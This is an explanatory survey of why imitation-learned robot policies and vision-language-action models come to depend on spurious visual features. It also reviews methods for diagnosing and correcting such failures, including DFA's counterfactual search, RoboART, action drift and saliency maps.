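# Human-in-the-loop correction of robot policies that fail because of spurious visual features

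## How robot controllers come to depend on irrelevant appearance

A household robot that learned in the factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs can fail when its owner asks for a glass one. The glass mug may have the same size and shape as the ceramic ones, so the arm needs no new movement to pick it up. The robot fails because its controller had come to depend on how the mugs looked. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*. Their system, DFA, was an early attempt to let the owner repair such a robot after delivery, and they tested it only in simulation. To repair the robot, someone has to find the aspect of appearance that caused the failure, a person has to judge whether it should matter, and the controller has to change accordingly.

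The controller is a *policy*, a learned function that turns what the robot observes into actions. The observations are mostly camera images, plus the robot's joint positions, and the actions are small movements of the arm and gripper. Many policies come from *imitation learning*, in which a person repeatedly guides the robot through the task and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded actions from the recorded images. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large policy of this kind, built on a pretrained vision-language model, that takes a written instruction along with the images. Developers adapt a VLA to a particular robot or task by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a small new dataset. Much of the recent research tests π0 and π0.5, two VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence.

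A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. Imitation learning trains a policy to match the demonstrations but does not directly constrain what it does elsewhere, so after a shift the policy may do almost anything. It is likely to fail when the shift changes a *spurious visual feature*, an aspect of appearance that accompanied the right action in training but is not a reason for it. Many papers call reliance on such a feature a shortcut. In imitation learning it is also called *causal confusion*, after a 2019 paper by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, because the policy bases its actions on things that accompanied the demonstrator's choices but did not cause them. To discuss appearance with a robot's owner, researchers break it into *concepts*, which are nameable properties of an object such as colour or material, each with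 a *value* such as red or glass.

### Two inputs that always move together

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a paper that proposes a teaching method, uses linear algebra to explain why training can settle on the wrong feature when the right one is in plain view. In its example, a robot learns to pick up a coffee cup from a counter where a bowl always stands next to the cup. The person demonstrating attends only to the cup, but the recordings are equally consistent with reaching for the cup and reaching for the spot beside the bowl.

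Suppose the policy is linear, so it multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The demonstrations form a matrix with one row per recorded moment and one column per input, and training looks for weights that turn this matrix into the recorded actions. If the demonstrator makes no errors and no column is a combination of the others, only the demonstrator's own weights do this. If some column is a combination of the others, the matrix has a null space containing non-zero vectors, which give zero when the matrix multiplies them. Adding any of these vectors to the demonstrator's weights changes no prediction on the training data, so training can produce any of the resulting weights and still fit the data perfectly.

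In a numerical version of this case, the positions of the cup and the bowl are coordinates in centimetres along the edge of the counter. The bowl stands directly behind the cup in every demonstration, so the two coordinates are always equal. The hand should go to the cup's coordinate, so the true weights are 1 on the cup and 0 on the bowl. But because cup minus bowl is always zero, the vector (1, −1) lies in the null space, and any two weights that sum to 1 reproduce every demonstration exactly.

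| Weight on cup | Weight on bowl | Reach, cup and bowl at 40 cm | Reach, cup at 40 cm and bowl at 60 cm | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 cm | 40 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 cm | 50 cm | 10 cm |
| 0 | 1 | 40 cm | 60 cm | 20 cm |

The usual least-squares method, which uses the pseudo-inverse of the matrix, returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, here 0.5 and 0.5. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same solution, because the two inputs are identical in every example and so their weights receive identical updates. If someone then moves the bowl 20 cm and leaves the cup alone, the robot reaches 10 cm to the side of the cup. No test with the bowl in its old place would have exposed this fault, because the robot made no errors there.

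More demonstrations of the same kind do not show how the weight is divided between cup and bowl. Each one adds a row with two equal numbers, which the vector (1, −1) also turns into zero, so any number of these rows establishes only that the weights sum to 1. If the demonstrator's hand shakes, extra rows average out the shaking, but this only improves the estimate of the sum. In this noiseless example, adding one demonstration with the bowl somewhere else determines both weights. If the cup is at 40 cm, the bowl is at 60 cm and the hand goes to 40 cm, the weights must be 1 for the cup and 0 for the bowl.

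Only an exact linear dependence between inputs produces a null space, though Dai and colleagues write as though any non-zero correlation did. When the bowl usually but not always follows the cup, the data still contain a little information for separating their effects. If the two positions have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the estimated cup weight is about 50 times what it would be for uncorrelated inputs (1/(1 − 0.99²)), and the teacher would need about fifty times as many demonstrations to reach the same precision. For someone teaching a robot in a kitchen, that is little better than an exact dependence, which no number of such demonstrations could resolve.

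A neural network that takes camera images as input is not linear, and the algebra does not predict which of the many fitting solutions its training will reach. But the same ambiguity remains, because if two features always occur together in the demonstrations, a network can fit the demonstrations equally well by relying on either one. When Dai and colleagues applied existing imitation methods to the coffee task, they found that the robot could learn to rely on the bowl, and then could not make coffee once the bowl was gone.

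### When the scene gives the instruction away

A VLA receives images and an instruction, which should determine which object matters. *APT* (2026) gives a short formal argument that training often gives the policy little reason to use the instruction. Suppose the scene nearly determines the instruction, as when nearly every scene with a closed drawer comes with the instruction to open it. Let ε be the uncertainty about the instruction, measured as entropy, that remains once the scene is known. Knowing the instruction can then reduce uncertainty about the right action by at most ε, so a policy that receives only images can bring its training loss to within ε of the best loss available to the full VLA. If each scene has exactly one instruction, ε is zero, and the image-only policy can match that best loss. *APT* adds that gradient descent will drift towards the vision-only solution because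 it is simpler, which is plausible but does not follow from the bound.

*LangForce* (2026) measured how much robot data reveal about the task without the instruction by training a VLA with the instruction masked. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, this model succeeded in 44.6% of runs, against 47.8% for the same architecture with instructions. The second model may still have used its instructions, but ignoring them would have lowered its success rate by only about three percentage points, which is a weak incentive to learn what they mean.

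*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines a visual shortcut as a visual feature that correlates with the identity of the task and that the policy uses in place of the instruction. When the scene contains a feature associated with one task but the instruction describes another, such a policy carries out the task that matches the feature. A policy can also use location as a shortcut. In scenes with several objects, it can succeed by going to where the named object usually stood. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) points out that such a policy can have a high success rate and still grasp the wrong object once the arrangement changes.

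Policies can also learn shortcuts from words in the instruction. In a case from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the word "red" had accompanied a downward movement throughout training. When the experimenters put the red object at the top, the word signaled a downward movement and the image an upward one. According to the paper, the two signals can cancel, so the policy predicts a speed near zero and the arm stalls until random noise gets it moving. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a more general version, in which the policy uses the instruction to select a familiar trajectory and vision only to adapt its execution. When a VLA fails, the cause may therefore be the instruction rather than the image.

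### Narrow and disconnected datasets

Training on a very large, varied dataset does not always break up these pairings. Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a pool of robot recordings from many laboratories, holds over a million episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues report that three policies trained on OXE all went to pick up a can of Coke when told to put a spoon on a towel. The spoon task comes from Bridge, one of the pooled datasets, and the Coke task occurs only in another, RT-1.

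Xing and colleagues trace such behaviour to two properties of the pool. Each constituent dataset varies little within itself, because a laboratory records a few tasks in a few scenes with cameras that seldom move. The datasets also share little with each other, which the paper calls fragmentation. The team examined 27 sub-datasets of OXE that several well-known policies have used for training. They passed the first image of every episode through two pretrained vision networks, which turn an image into a list of numbers, and computed how close together these lists were. By this measure, every sub-dataset was far less varied than ordinary image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed for variety, was less varied by several orders of magnitude. The measure uses an exponential of squared distance, so the ordering is more reliable than the size of the gap. Most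 of the sub-datasets contain fewer than ten distinct tasks. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of the possible pairs of sub-datasets have any task in common.

Xing and colleagues connect these properties to shortcuts with a calculation for two sub-datasets that share no camera viewpoint or task, and within which viewpoint and task vary independently. They measure the link between viewpoint and task in the combined data by normalised mutual information, which runs from 0, when the two are independent, to 1, when each determines the other. They prove that this value equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of viewpoint and task in the two sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one task in each sub-dataset, C is 0 and the value is 1. With two equally common viewpoints and two equally common tasks in each, C is 4 and the value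 falls to 0.5.

That fall comes entirely from the denominator, which grows with diversity. The mutual information before normalisation is exactly one bit in both cases, because every viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset an image came from and hence which tasks are possible. Sharing viewpoints and tasks between the sub-datasets reduces the mutual information itself, and a second proposition in the paper gives an upper limit on the link between viewpoint and task that falls to zero as the overlap becomes complete. The limit holds if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets, but not in general, so a token amount of shared data is not enough. Suppose both sub-datasets contain tasks A and B and both a left and a right camera, but the first has task A in 90% of its episodes and the left camera in 90%, while the second has each in 10%. The overlap is complete, so the limit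 should be zero, but in the pooled data A still goes with the left camera, or B with the right one, 82% of the time.

The main evidence comes from experiments in the simulator LIBERO, where a robot arm had to place a bowl on a red plate in ten tasks that differed in the bowl's starting position. The team built two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own set of bowl positions, trained policies on both together, and then tested them with the pairing swapped. People watched a video of every *rollout*, a run of the policy from a starting scene to the end of the task, and scored it 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous case and 0 for none. The team tested Diffusion Policy, which sees images but no instruction; MiniVLA, a VLA with under a billion parameters; and π0, which the team fine-tuned from its pretrained state.

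Widening the range of camera angles within each sub-dataset, or reducing the distance between the two ranges, took all three policies from relying completely on the shortcut to succeeding at least sometimes on the swapped pairings. The shortcut score fell before success rose, so a policy can stop using the wrong cue before it learns the right one. Even π0, despite its extensive pretraining, had relied on the shortcut. Adding more bowl positions to each sub-dataset did not help Diffusion Policy, probably because it receives no instruction indicating what matters. The team chose its camera ranges to find the region where behaviour shifts, so the results show the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its typical size.

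One test shows why variety alone is a poor target. When the team raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairings dropped to zero. The equivalent in the kitchen counter example is moving the bowl to many new places but always moving the cup with it.

The same thing happened with π0 on a physical robot arm. The team recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed only from the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, filmed only from the right. Both bags were on the table throughout. After fine-tuning on these recordings, the policy often ignored the instruction and did the task paired with the camera position. When the pairings were swapped, the mean shortcut score was 0.6 and the success rate was 0.2. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides, lowered the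 shortcut score to 0 and raised the success rate to 0.75. With these additions, camera position no longer determined the task in the training data, even though neither bag's task had been filmed from the other side.

Generated images served as a partial substitute through *data augmentation*, which makes extra training examples by altering the images in existing ones while keeping the actions. When a generative model redrew each scene from the other camera's viewpoint, the shortcut score was 0.15 and success was 0.55. In a related test, where each of two fruits had its own camera and background, pasting the fruits into each other's scenes cut the score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in a comparable simulation. With ten trials per condition, one type of arm and a handful of objects, the direction of these effects is credible, but their size is not well established.

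Xing and colleagues also suggest why policies trained on OXE rely more on images than on words. The sub-datasets look very different from one another, but their instructions are similar because most robot tasks amount to picking, placing, opening and closing. A feature that varies more between sub-datasets produces larger gradients early in training, so the policy learns it sooner. They derive this for a linear model that starts from zero and offer it as a hypothesis for real networks. They do not identify which cues a policy trained on all of OXE relies on.

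Robot controllers do not always come to depend on irrelevant appearance. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three VLAs on 16,000 simulated demonstrations of 80 household tasks, half of them in cluttered scenes. The best of the three, π0.5, succeeded in 65% of runs on twelve tasks of medium difficulty under normal conditions. Its success rate was still 65% with new surface materials, furniture textures and unseen objects, and 69% with changes in lighting, blur and small image shifts, though that rise may partly be chance. Rephrased instructions lowered it to 58%. Clutter did more harm, most of all to a version of π0.5 trained only on tidy scenes, which succeeded in 71% of runs in tidy scenes and 24% in cluttered ones.

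When a robot fails, colour or texture is therefore not necessarily the cause. However, Li and colleagues altered appearance without regard to task. They did not pair a cue that had accompanied one task with the instruction for another, the arrangement that exposed the shortcuts in π0. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) still describes VLAs as brittle under visual distribution shift.

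### Relevance depends on the user

A concept is *task-relevant* if a change in it should change the robot's behaviour, given what the user wants, and *task-irrelevant* if it should not. The bowl and the camera angle are irrelevant because nobody fetching a cup or moving a snack bag cares about them. Colour and material are harder to classify because their relevance can depend on the user.

Whether a mug's colour is relevant depends on the task. If a robot has learned with red mugs and its owner, whose only mug is blue, says "get my mug", colour is irrelevant and the robot should handle the blue mug exactly as it handled the red ones. But if a neighbour with the same robot has a red mug and a blue mug on the table and says "get the blue mug", a policy that ignores colour has no basis for choosing between them.

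Peng and colleagues divide distribution shift into two kinds. In a state shift, the scene differs from training, for example because the mug is glass or a cat has walked in. In a reward shift, the user's aim differs from the one used in training. The reward is a number that scores how well behaviour meets an aim. A factory may have trained the robot to get apples, for example, while the user would be happy with any fruit. Their navigation experiments pair "go to any goal" with "go to the yellow goal", so a change of colour matters only under the second aim. Even the glass mug is open to dispute, since its owner might consider it a cup and not want the robot to bring it when told to "get my mug".

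Some robots plan their motions to score well on an explicit weighted sum of *reward features*, which are named, measurable quantities such as the distance to a laptop. As with the cup and the bowl, if two reward features rise and fall together in all of the person's demonstrations, the robot cannot work out their separate weights from those demonstrations.

Better data cannot close this second gap. Recordings in which the bowl moves independently of the cup can show which of them the demonstrator was using, but no recording made in a factory can show what a later owner will mean by "my mug", so the owner has to be asked. People seem able to answer such questions. Peng and colleagues gave 20 participants some tasks with a stated preference that made the changed concept matter, such as going to the blue object. In 79% of those cases, participants recognised that a changed version, such as one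 with a red object, would not satisfy the preference. The experimenters assigned the preferences, so this figure measures how well people apply a preference they are given, not how much real owners' preferences differ.

Personal belongings are the extreme case, because the details that identify them, such as a pattern or a chip on the rim, are ones a policy has to disregard to handle cups in general. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2025) tested whether a physical robot could select a particular person's object from among three of the same category, for instance three slippers. With π0.5 unaided, the robot chose correctly in 30% of trials, about the rate expected from guessing. The same unmodified policy reached 80% when a separate program compared the scene with a few photographs of the person's object, tinted the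 match in the camera image and rewrote the instruction to name the tint. The robot could already do the physical task but lacked a usable signal for which object was meant.

A visual cue that is irrelevant for one user can matter to another, which limits what a developer can safely fix in advance. Training on images with randomly altered colours is a standard way to make a policy robust, but Dai and colleagues warn that it can further confuse a robot whose user wants objects of a specific colour. A repair that makes the policy ignore a cue that matters for some task or user is called *over-correction*. For example, a software update that teaches every robot to disregard the colour of mugs would help a user who owns a single blue mug, but would leave a neighbour's robot unable to tell which of two mugs to bring.

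## Finding which visual feature caused the failure

### Ruling out other causes

A robot may fail to fetch a glass mug for reasons unrelated to the mug's appearance. It may have misinterpreted the request, the mug may have been outside the area that the demonstrations covered, or the policy may never have learned the grasp. Searching through colours and materials will not reveal any of these causes.

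*Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, a 2022 workshop paper, separates goal failures, in which the policy misidentifies what the user wants, from policy failures, in which it has the right goal but cannot reach it. The two can look identical to an observer. An arm that closes on empty air beside a blue mug may have been reaching for something else, or may have reached for the mug badly. The researchers trained a policy with an attention mechanism that masks part of the image, and showed people the masked image as well as the robot's actions. If the mask hides the blue mug, the policy has probably mistaken the goal. Participants inferred the kind of failure significantly better with the mask than from the actions alone, and their answers improved later fine-tuning. This test only works if the policy was trained with the mask. With a VLA, the owner can get some of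 the same information by rewording the instruction without changing the scene.

An observer can also blame a change in appearance for a failure caused by a change in position. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a grasping policy trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in varied places on a table. The policy succeeded in about 65% of trials under normal conditions and about as often with a person standing close to the table, but in only about 10% after the team changed the table's height by a few centimetres. If someone had replaced a white table with a slightly lower black one, they would probably have blamed the colour for the failures.

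*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) treats a missing skill as a different level of failure from misperception. Its example is a policy that failed all 64 attempts to pick up a flat box. Recolouring the object will not help a policy that has never learned the grasp it needs.

Policies also fail by chance. In another of the paper's cases, an AI system that inspected a failing policy concluded that the policy confused its target with yellow-looking distractors, and that noise in the first few action predictions decided the outcome. A policy with a 65% success rate fails in 35% of its runs even when the scene stays the same. If the owner swaps the mug after a failure, the next run will succeed 65% of the time even if the swap made no difference. Three failures in a row would happen by chance only about 4% of the time (0.35³), so it is worth repeating the run a few times in the unchanged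 scene before searching for a visual cause.

### How DFA searches for the cause

DFA takes a deployed camera-driven policy and looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot behave correctly. The robot has not yet behaved correctly in this scene, so the person has to provide the correct behavior for comparison.

If the user judges that the policy failed in the new scene, they demonstrate the task once from the same starting position. A program then converts the starting image into a table of concepts, which records whether each object is present and its properties, such as colour and shape. The program changes one or more entries, draws the corresponding scene, and runs the policy in it from start to finish. This run, called a *counterfactual demonstration*, shows what the policy would have done had the scene looked different. If the policy's actions stay close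 to the user's at every step, the edit is a candidate explanation. The program picks the candidate with the fewest changes.

In symbols, the search solves the following problem:

minimise over Δφ: Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s′)ᵢⱼ], subject to |a′ₜ − hₜ| < ε for every time step t

Here s is the starting scene in which the robot failed, and s′ is the edited copy. Φ is the function that turns an image into its table of concepts, so Φ(s)ᵢⱼ is the value of concept j for object i, such as the material of the mug. The edit Δφ is the set of changes that turns Φ(s) into Φ(s′). The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the changed entries. At step t, the policy takes action a′ₜ in the edited scene and the person takes action hₜ in the real scene. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions' coordinates, and ε is the largest difference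 that still counts as a match.

Suppose the failed scene contains a glass mug and a blue bowl. Turning either the bowl or the mug red doesn't change what the arm does, but making the mug ceramic causes the arm to follow the person's path. Making the mug ceramic and the bowl red also works, but it takes two changes instead of one, so the search returns the mug's material. If changing the mug's colour had also worked, the two single changes would have tied, and the person would have had to choose between them.

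The search identifies a feature that the policy depends on, but doesn't show whether that feature should matter for the task. If a robot trained only with red mugs fails on a blue one, the search finds that it succeeds when the mug is red, and returns colour. It can return the same answer for an owner who has a single blue mug and wants colour ignored, and for a neighbour who needs the robot to tell two mugs apart by colour. DFA therefore shows the user the failed and successful runs and asks whether the concept should matter. This comparison helped participants in Peng and colleagues' study identify what had changed.

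### What the search costs and assumes

Peng and colleagues tried every edit, which is practical only when the list of concepts is short. Their simplest environment has one concept, colour, with four values, so two objects allow just six single changes. VIMA, a simulated tabletop where an arm picks up and places objects, has 29 shapes and 81 colours. Each object can change to 28 other shapes or 80 other colours, so two objects allow 216 single changes. There are many more possible edits that change two of the four attributes (two shapes and two colours) at once.

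| Attributes changed | Possible edited scenes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 216 |
| 2 | 16,144 |
| 3 | 483,840 |
| 4 | 5,017,600 |

These counts are calculated from the sizes of the two lists and exclude edits that add or remove an object. At thirty seconds per run, 216 runs would take just under two hours and 16,144 would take more than five days. A simulator can run faster and in parallel, unlike a physical arm.

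As a shortcut, DFA first tests whether an object's presence affects the behaviour, and tests its colours and shapes only if it does. This helps most with distractors. Removing the mug that the robot is supposed to fetch always changes the behaviour, so the test cannot rule out the target object. The search also had privileged access to the ordering of the objects, which Peng and colleagues list among its limitations.

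A large search also raises the risk of a false answer. If one edit in a thousand brought the policy's actions close to the demonstration by chance, a search through 216 single edits would produce at least one false match about 19% of the time, and a search through the double edits would produce about 16 false matches. Preferring the smallest edit reduces this risk somewhat, as does a small ε. But if ε is too small, the search may reject the true cause, because even with a familiar mug the policy will not move exactly as the person did.

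Matching actions step by step is easier in DFA's test environments than it would be in a kitchen. An action in VIMA is a whole pick-and-place movement described by four numbers, and the simplest navigation task lasts twenty steps. A policy for a physical arm usually produces hundreds of small movements, and if the person hesitates for a second, the later steps no longer line up. Peng and colleagues mention that the search could use measures that compare whole paths. In their user study, the demonstrations came from an oracle rather than the participants, so the experiments do not show how well the search works with an ordinary person's demonstration.

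The designers must also know in advance which kinds of concept can change, though not their new values. Peng and colleagues assume only that the list contains some of the possible causes. In one of their tests, they moved the goal from the bottom right corner to the bottom left, a change that no edit to an object's colour can undo. The search then returns nothing, and the person can correctly conclude that the cause is not on the list. Camera position, a spurious cue for π0 in the experiments by Xing and colleagues, would also be missing from any list of object properties. An empty result is useful because the person then knows to look elsewhere, but a search of an incomplete list may also return an accidental match and mislead them.

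The assumption of a faithful editor is harder to meet outside a simulator. All three of DFA's test environments render their images from a description of the scene, so the software can change a mug's colour without changing anything else. An image editor that replaces glass with ceramic in a photograph may also alter the shadow, the reflections and whatever was visible through the glass. If the robot then succeeds, any of these changes could be the reason. The editor also has to edit new images throughout the run, because every movement of the arm changes what the cameras see next, and a single edited photograph shows only how the policy responds to that photograph.

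### Predicting failures from edited images

Some later methods need only that single response. Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built RoboART, which edits real camera images to predict, before deployment, which conditions will make a camera-driven policy fail. An engineer lists the conditions, such as a red table or a laptop beside the objects. An image generator applies each condition to photographs from the start of normal runs, producing four versions of each photograph. A vision-language model then picks the best version or rejects all four.

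RoboART predicts a policy's success rate under a new condition without running the policy in the edited scenes. It measures how far the policy's internal representation of an edited image lies from its representations of normal images, and flags the image as anomalous if the distance exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that the share of normal images flagged equals the policy's failure rate under normal conditions. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that are not flagged. If RoboART flags 70 of 100 images with a blue table, it predicts a 30% success rate with that table.

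The team compared the predictions with more than 500 trials on a physical arm, covering twelve conditions and two policies. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other, and their rank correlations with the measured rates were 0.8 and 0.7. The error for the second policy is probably more than chance, because estimating success rates from about 20 trials each would by itself give an average error of at most about 0.09. Majumdar and colleagues, however, describe 0.19 as roughly within that noise. The errors were no smaller when the team used real photographs of the changed scenes (0.20 and 0.21), so the image editing does not seem to be the main weakness, though the team had only a fifth as many photographs as edited images.

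Known faults in the edited images include shadows that do not move when the lighting changes and new objects that look different in the overhead and wrist camera views. RoboART also analyzes only the first moment of each run, and it cannot detect changes that do not show in an image, such as a heavier mug. It measures how unfamiliar an image is, but a policy may still perform well on an unfamiliar image.

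D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, measure the policy's response more directly. They take a moment from an existing demonstration, produce a second image with altered lighting or an added object, and run the policy on both images. The robot and the original objects are in the same places in both, so the action should be the same. The action drift is the difference between the two actions, scaled so that no single joint dominates and averaged over several moments. A large drift means that something irrelevant in the image is influencing the policy.

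They tested this in simulation, on one policy that passes a cube between two arms and another that stacks cubes. Both policies succeeded in at least 90% of runs in clean scenes and about 30% across 22 altered conditions, but they were sensitive to different alterations.

| Condition | Success, passing a cube | Success, stacking cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scene | 96% | 90% |
| Table and background appearance | 9% | 71% |
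| Lighting and shadows | 44% | 57% |
| Distractor objects | 33% | 0% |
| Cloth under the objects | 22% | 41% |

Distractors were the main danger for the stacking robot but not for the passing robot, so an engineer who generalized from the first would have misjudged the second. Action drift ranked the conditions in nearly the same order as the measured failure rate for both robots, with rank correlations of 0.88 for passing and 0.95 for stacking. Computing it took about 15 minutes on a modest graphics card and needed no new robot runs.

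Drift can be misleading because small errors can accumulate over a run until the gripper misses, while a large change of action may be a valid alternative route to the same goal. For policies that sample their actions at random, such as diffusion policies, D'urso and colleagues recommend averaging over several samples. They also point out that their method can only find weaknesses to conditions on its list of candidates, a limit it shares with DFA and RoboART.

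The researchers chose all 22 alterations so that the demonstrated action would remain correct, which means they had decided what was irrelevant to the task before computing anything. If they had also changed the colour of the target cube, drift would have shown whether the policy responded to colour. But that response might have been correct, because the task specifies stacking a green cube on a yellow one.

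Action drift and RoboART's predictions rank conditions and do not explain a particular failure, but they could shorten a search like DFA's. A program could apply each of the 216 single edits to a few frames of the person's demonstration, keep the handful that bring the policy's predicted action closest to the person's, and test only those in full runs. This method would miss any edit whose benefit appears only later in a run.

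### Choosing among candidate sets of causes

Another approach prepares for the problem during training. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two identical networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and the other on the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings well, but the network drives badly on the road because the light comes on only once the car is already braking. The second network has to respond to a pedestrian ahead instead, and it drives well.

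As with the cup and the bowl, testing on more recordings of the same kind does not reveal the fault. De Haan and colleagues cite other researchers' comparison of two policies in a realistic driving simulation. The policy that received the car's recent positions predicted unseen demonstrations better than the one that did not, but it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

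Their remedy starts by describing the scene as n separate factors, each of which may or may not have influenced the expert. That allows 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or more than a billion for 30 factors. They train a single network to cover all of these sets, rather than a separate policy for each. During training, they set a random selection of the factors to zero and give the network the result, along with a string of ones and zeros that records which factors were zeroed. After training, choosing a string gives the policy for the corresponding set of causes.

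The program can find the right string by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. In the driving example, candidates that use the brake light disagree with those that use the pedestrian when a pedestrian steps out and the light is off, and the expert's answer favours those that use the pedestrian. If no expert is available, the program can run the candidates and record each one's total reward. In both cases, a linear regression estimates how much each factor contributes to the score, so the program learns n weights instead of 2ⁿ scores. The regression treats the contributions as independent, which is a simplification when two factors are useful only together.

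On two simple control tasks, with the previous action added as a misleading input, both methods found the correct causes, and running the candidates took only tens of attempts. For three Atari games, the team compressed the screen into 30 or 50 learned factors. Running the candidates improved play in all three games and, in two of them, matched a policy that had never seen the misleading input. Expert queries did not help with the games, probably because agreement with the expert predicts the score imperfectly.

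The method needs each factor to describe only one thing. In one control task, mixing the inputs with a random rotation, so that each number combined all of them, lowered the reward after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165. Camera images of a kitchen are not already separated into such factors, and separating them with the learned compression that worked for Pong is much harder. The network also has to be trained with masked inputs from the beginning, whereas DFA can treat a finished policy as a black box. Running the candidates means letting policies with the wrong causes act, which is harmless in Pong but could be dangerous in a car. The method also recovers the causes behind the demonstrating expert's actions, and that expert may not share the later owner's preferences.

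*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) adapts the masked network to reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards instead of demonstrations, and uses it to check a trained policy before deployment. The policies it checks act on a short list of named features rather than camera images.

ReCCoVER starts from critical states, in which the policy is about to collect a large reward, such as when a taxi has just reached its passenger's destination. It changes the value of one feature and leaves the rest alone, which breaks any link between that feature and the others. It keeps only the altered states that the policy has rarely met before (at most once, in the experiments) and runs the policy in them for a few steps. If the policy fails, it may have relied on the broken link, or the alteration may have made the task impossible, for instance by moving the goal out of reach. To tell which,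 ReCCoVER takes the same altered state and runs policies that use other subsets of the features. If one of them succeeds, the task was possible, and the original policy's choice of features is probably at fault.

DFA does not need this control because it searches in the opposite direction, starting from a failure and looking for an edit that leads to success. An impossible edited scene therefore produces no match, and the person's demonstration shows that the original scene was solvable.

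In the taxi test, each passenger had a descriptor that usually indicated the destination. Gajcin and Dusparic trained a policy to use the descriptor and ignore the destination. ReCCoVER examined 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each possible destination, all with the passenger about to get out. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination does not yet matter. In a traffic test, a policy had learned to copy the car in front and ignore the traffic light, and ReCCoVER flagged the case in which that car drives through a red light. Elsewhere on the road, the policy needs the other car's movement to avoid a collision. A feature can therefore be misleading at one moment and essential at another, and a search that gives one result for a whole run, as DFA's does, cannot capture this change.

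The evidence for ReCCoVER is preliminary, as Gajcin and Dusparic acknowledge. They planted each fault themselves, picked out the problem regions by hand, and, in the taxi test, gave the program only four of the 32 possible feature subsets, including the correct one.

### Looking inside the policy

A saliency map uses the network's internal calculations to colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the output, and it needs no edited scenes or extra runs. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) applies such a method to failed runs of OpenVLA, a widely studied VLA, on nine tasks. When the instruction was to move a blue plastic bottle near a sponge, the map highlighted a can of Coke, an object that had appeared often in training. This fits the finding by Xing and colleagues that policies trained on pooled data go to the Coke can when told to do something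 else.

Such a map shows a place in the image but doesn't identify which property there caused the failure. If it highlights the glass mug, the cause could be the material, colour, shape or position, and the owner would need to know which. The map may also highlight the wrong place. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation on image classifiers with planted faults. They added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to all the training images of one class, and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on the addition. They also trained normal networks that did not rely on it.

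When an image contained the tag, the faulty networks' maps usually highlighted it, but so did the maps of the normal networks, which were not using the tag. The normal networks' maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where two random images score well below 0.1. Saliency maps can apparently highlight a prominent object whether or not it affects the decision, so the highlighted Coke can is a reason to remove the can and run the robot again, but does not yet show that the can caused the failure. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the networks that depended on background blur, which has no distinct outline to highlight. Changes of lighting or surface finish may be similarly hard to identify in robot images.

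Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they were to recommend a classifier. Participants who did not know about the planted cue did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers with any type of explanation. Their median rating was 3 with explanations and 4 with predictions alone. Among participants who knew what cues to look for, the median was still 3 with saliency maps. It fell to 2 only with a method that measures a network's reliance on a concept the user names in advance. People therefore did best when they had a specific cue to test, which a list of concepts like DFA's provides.

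Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute part of this conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks, then trained a separate program to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. Given saliency maps from new networks, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps therefore do contain information about hidden cues, but often in a form that people cannot see. However, the program had learned from many networks with the same planted cue, whereas a robot's owner has only one policy, with an unknown fault. Both studies used image classifiers, so it is uncertain how far their results carry over to robot policies.

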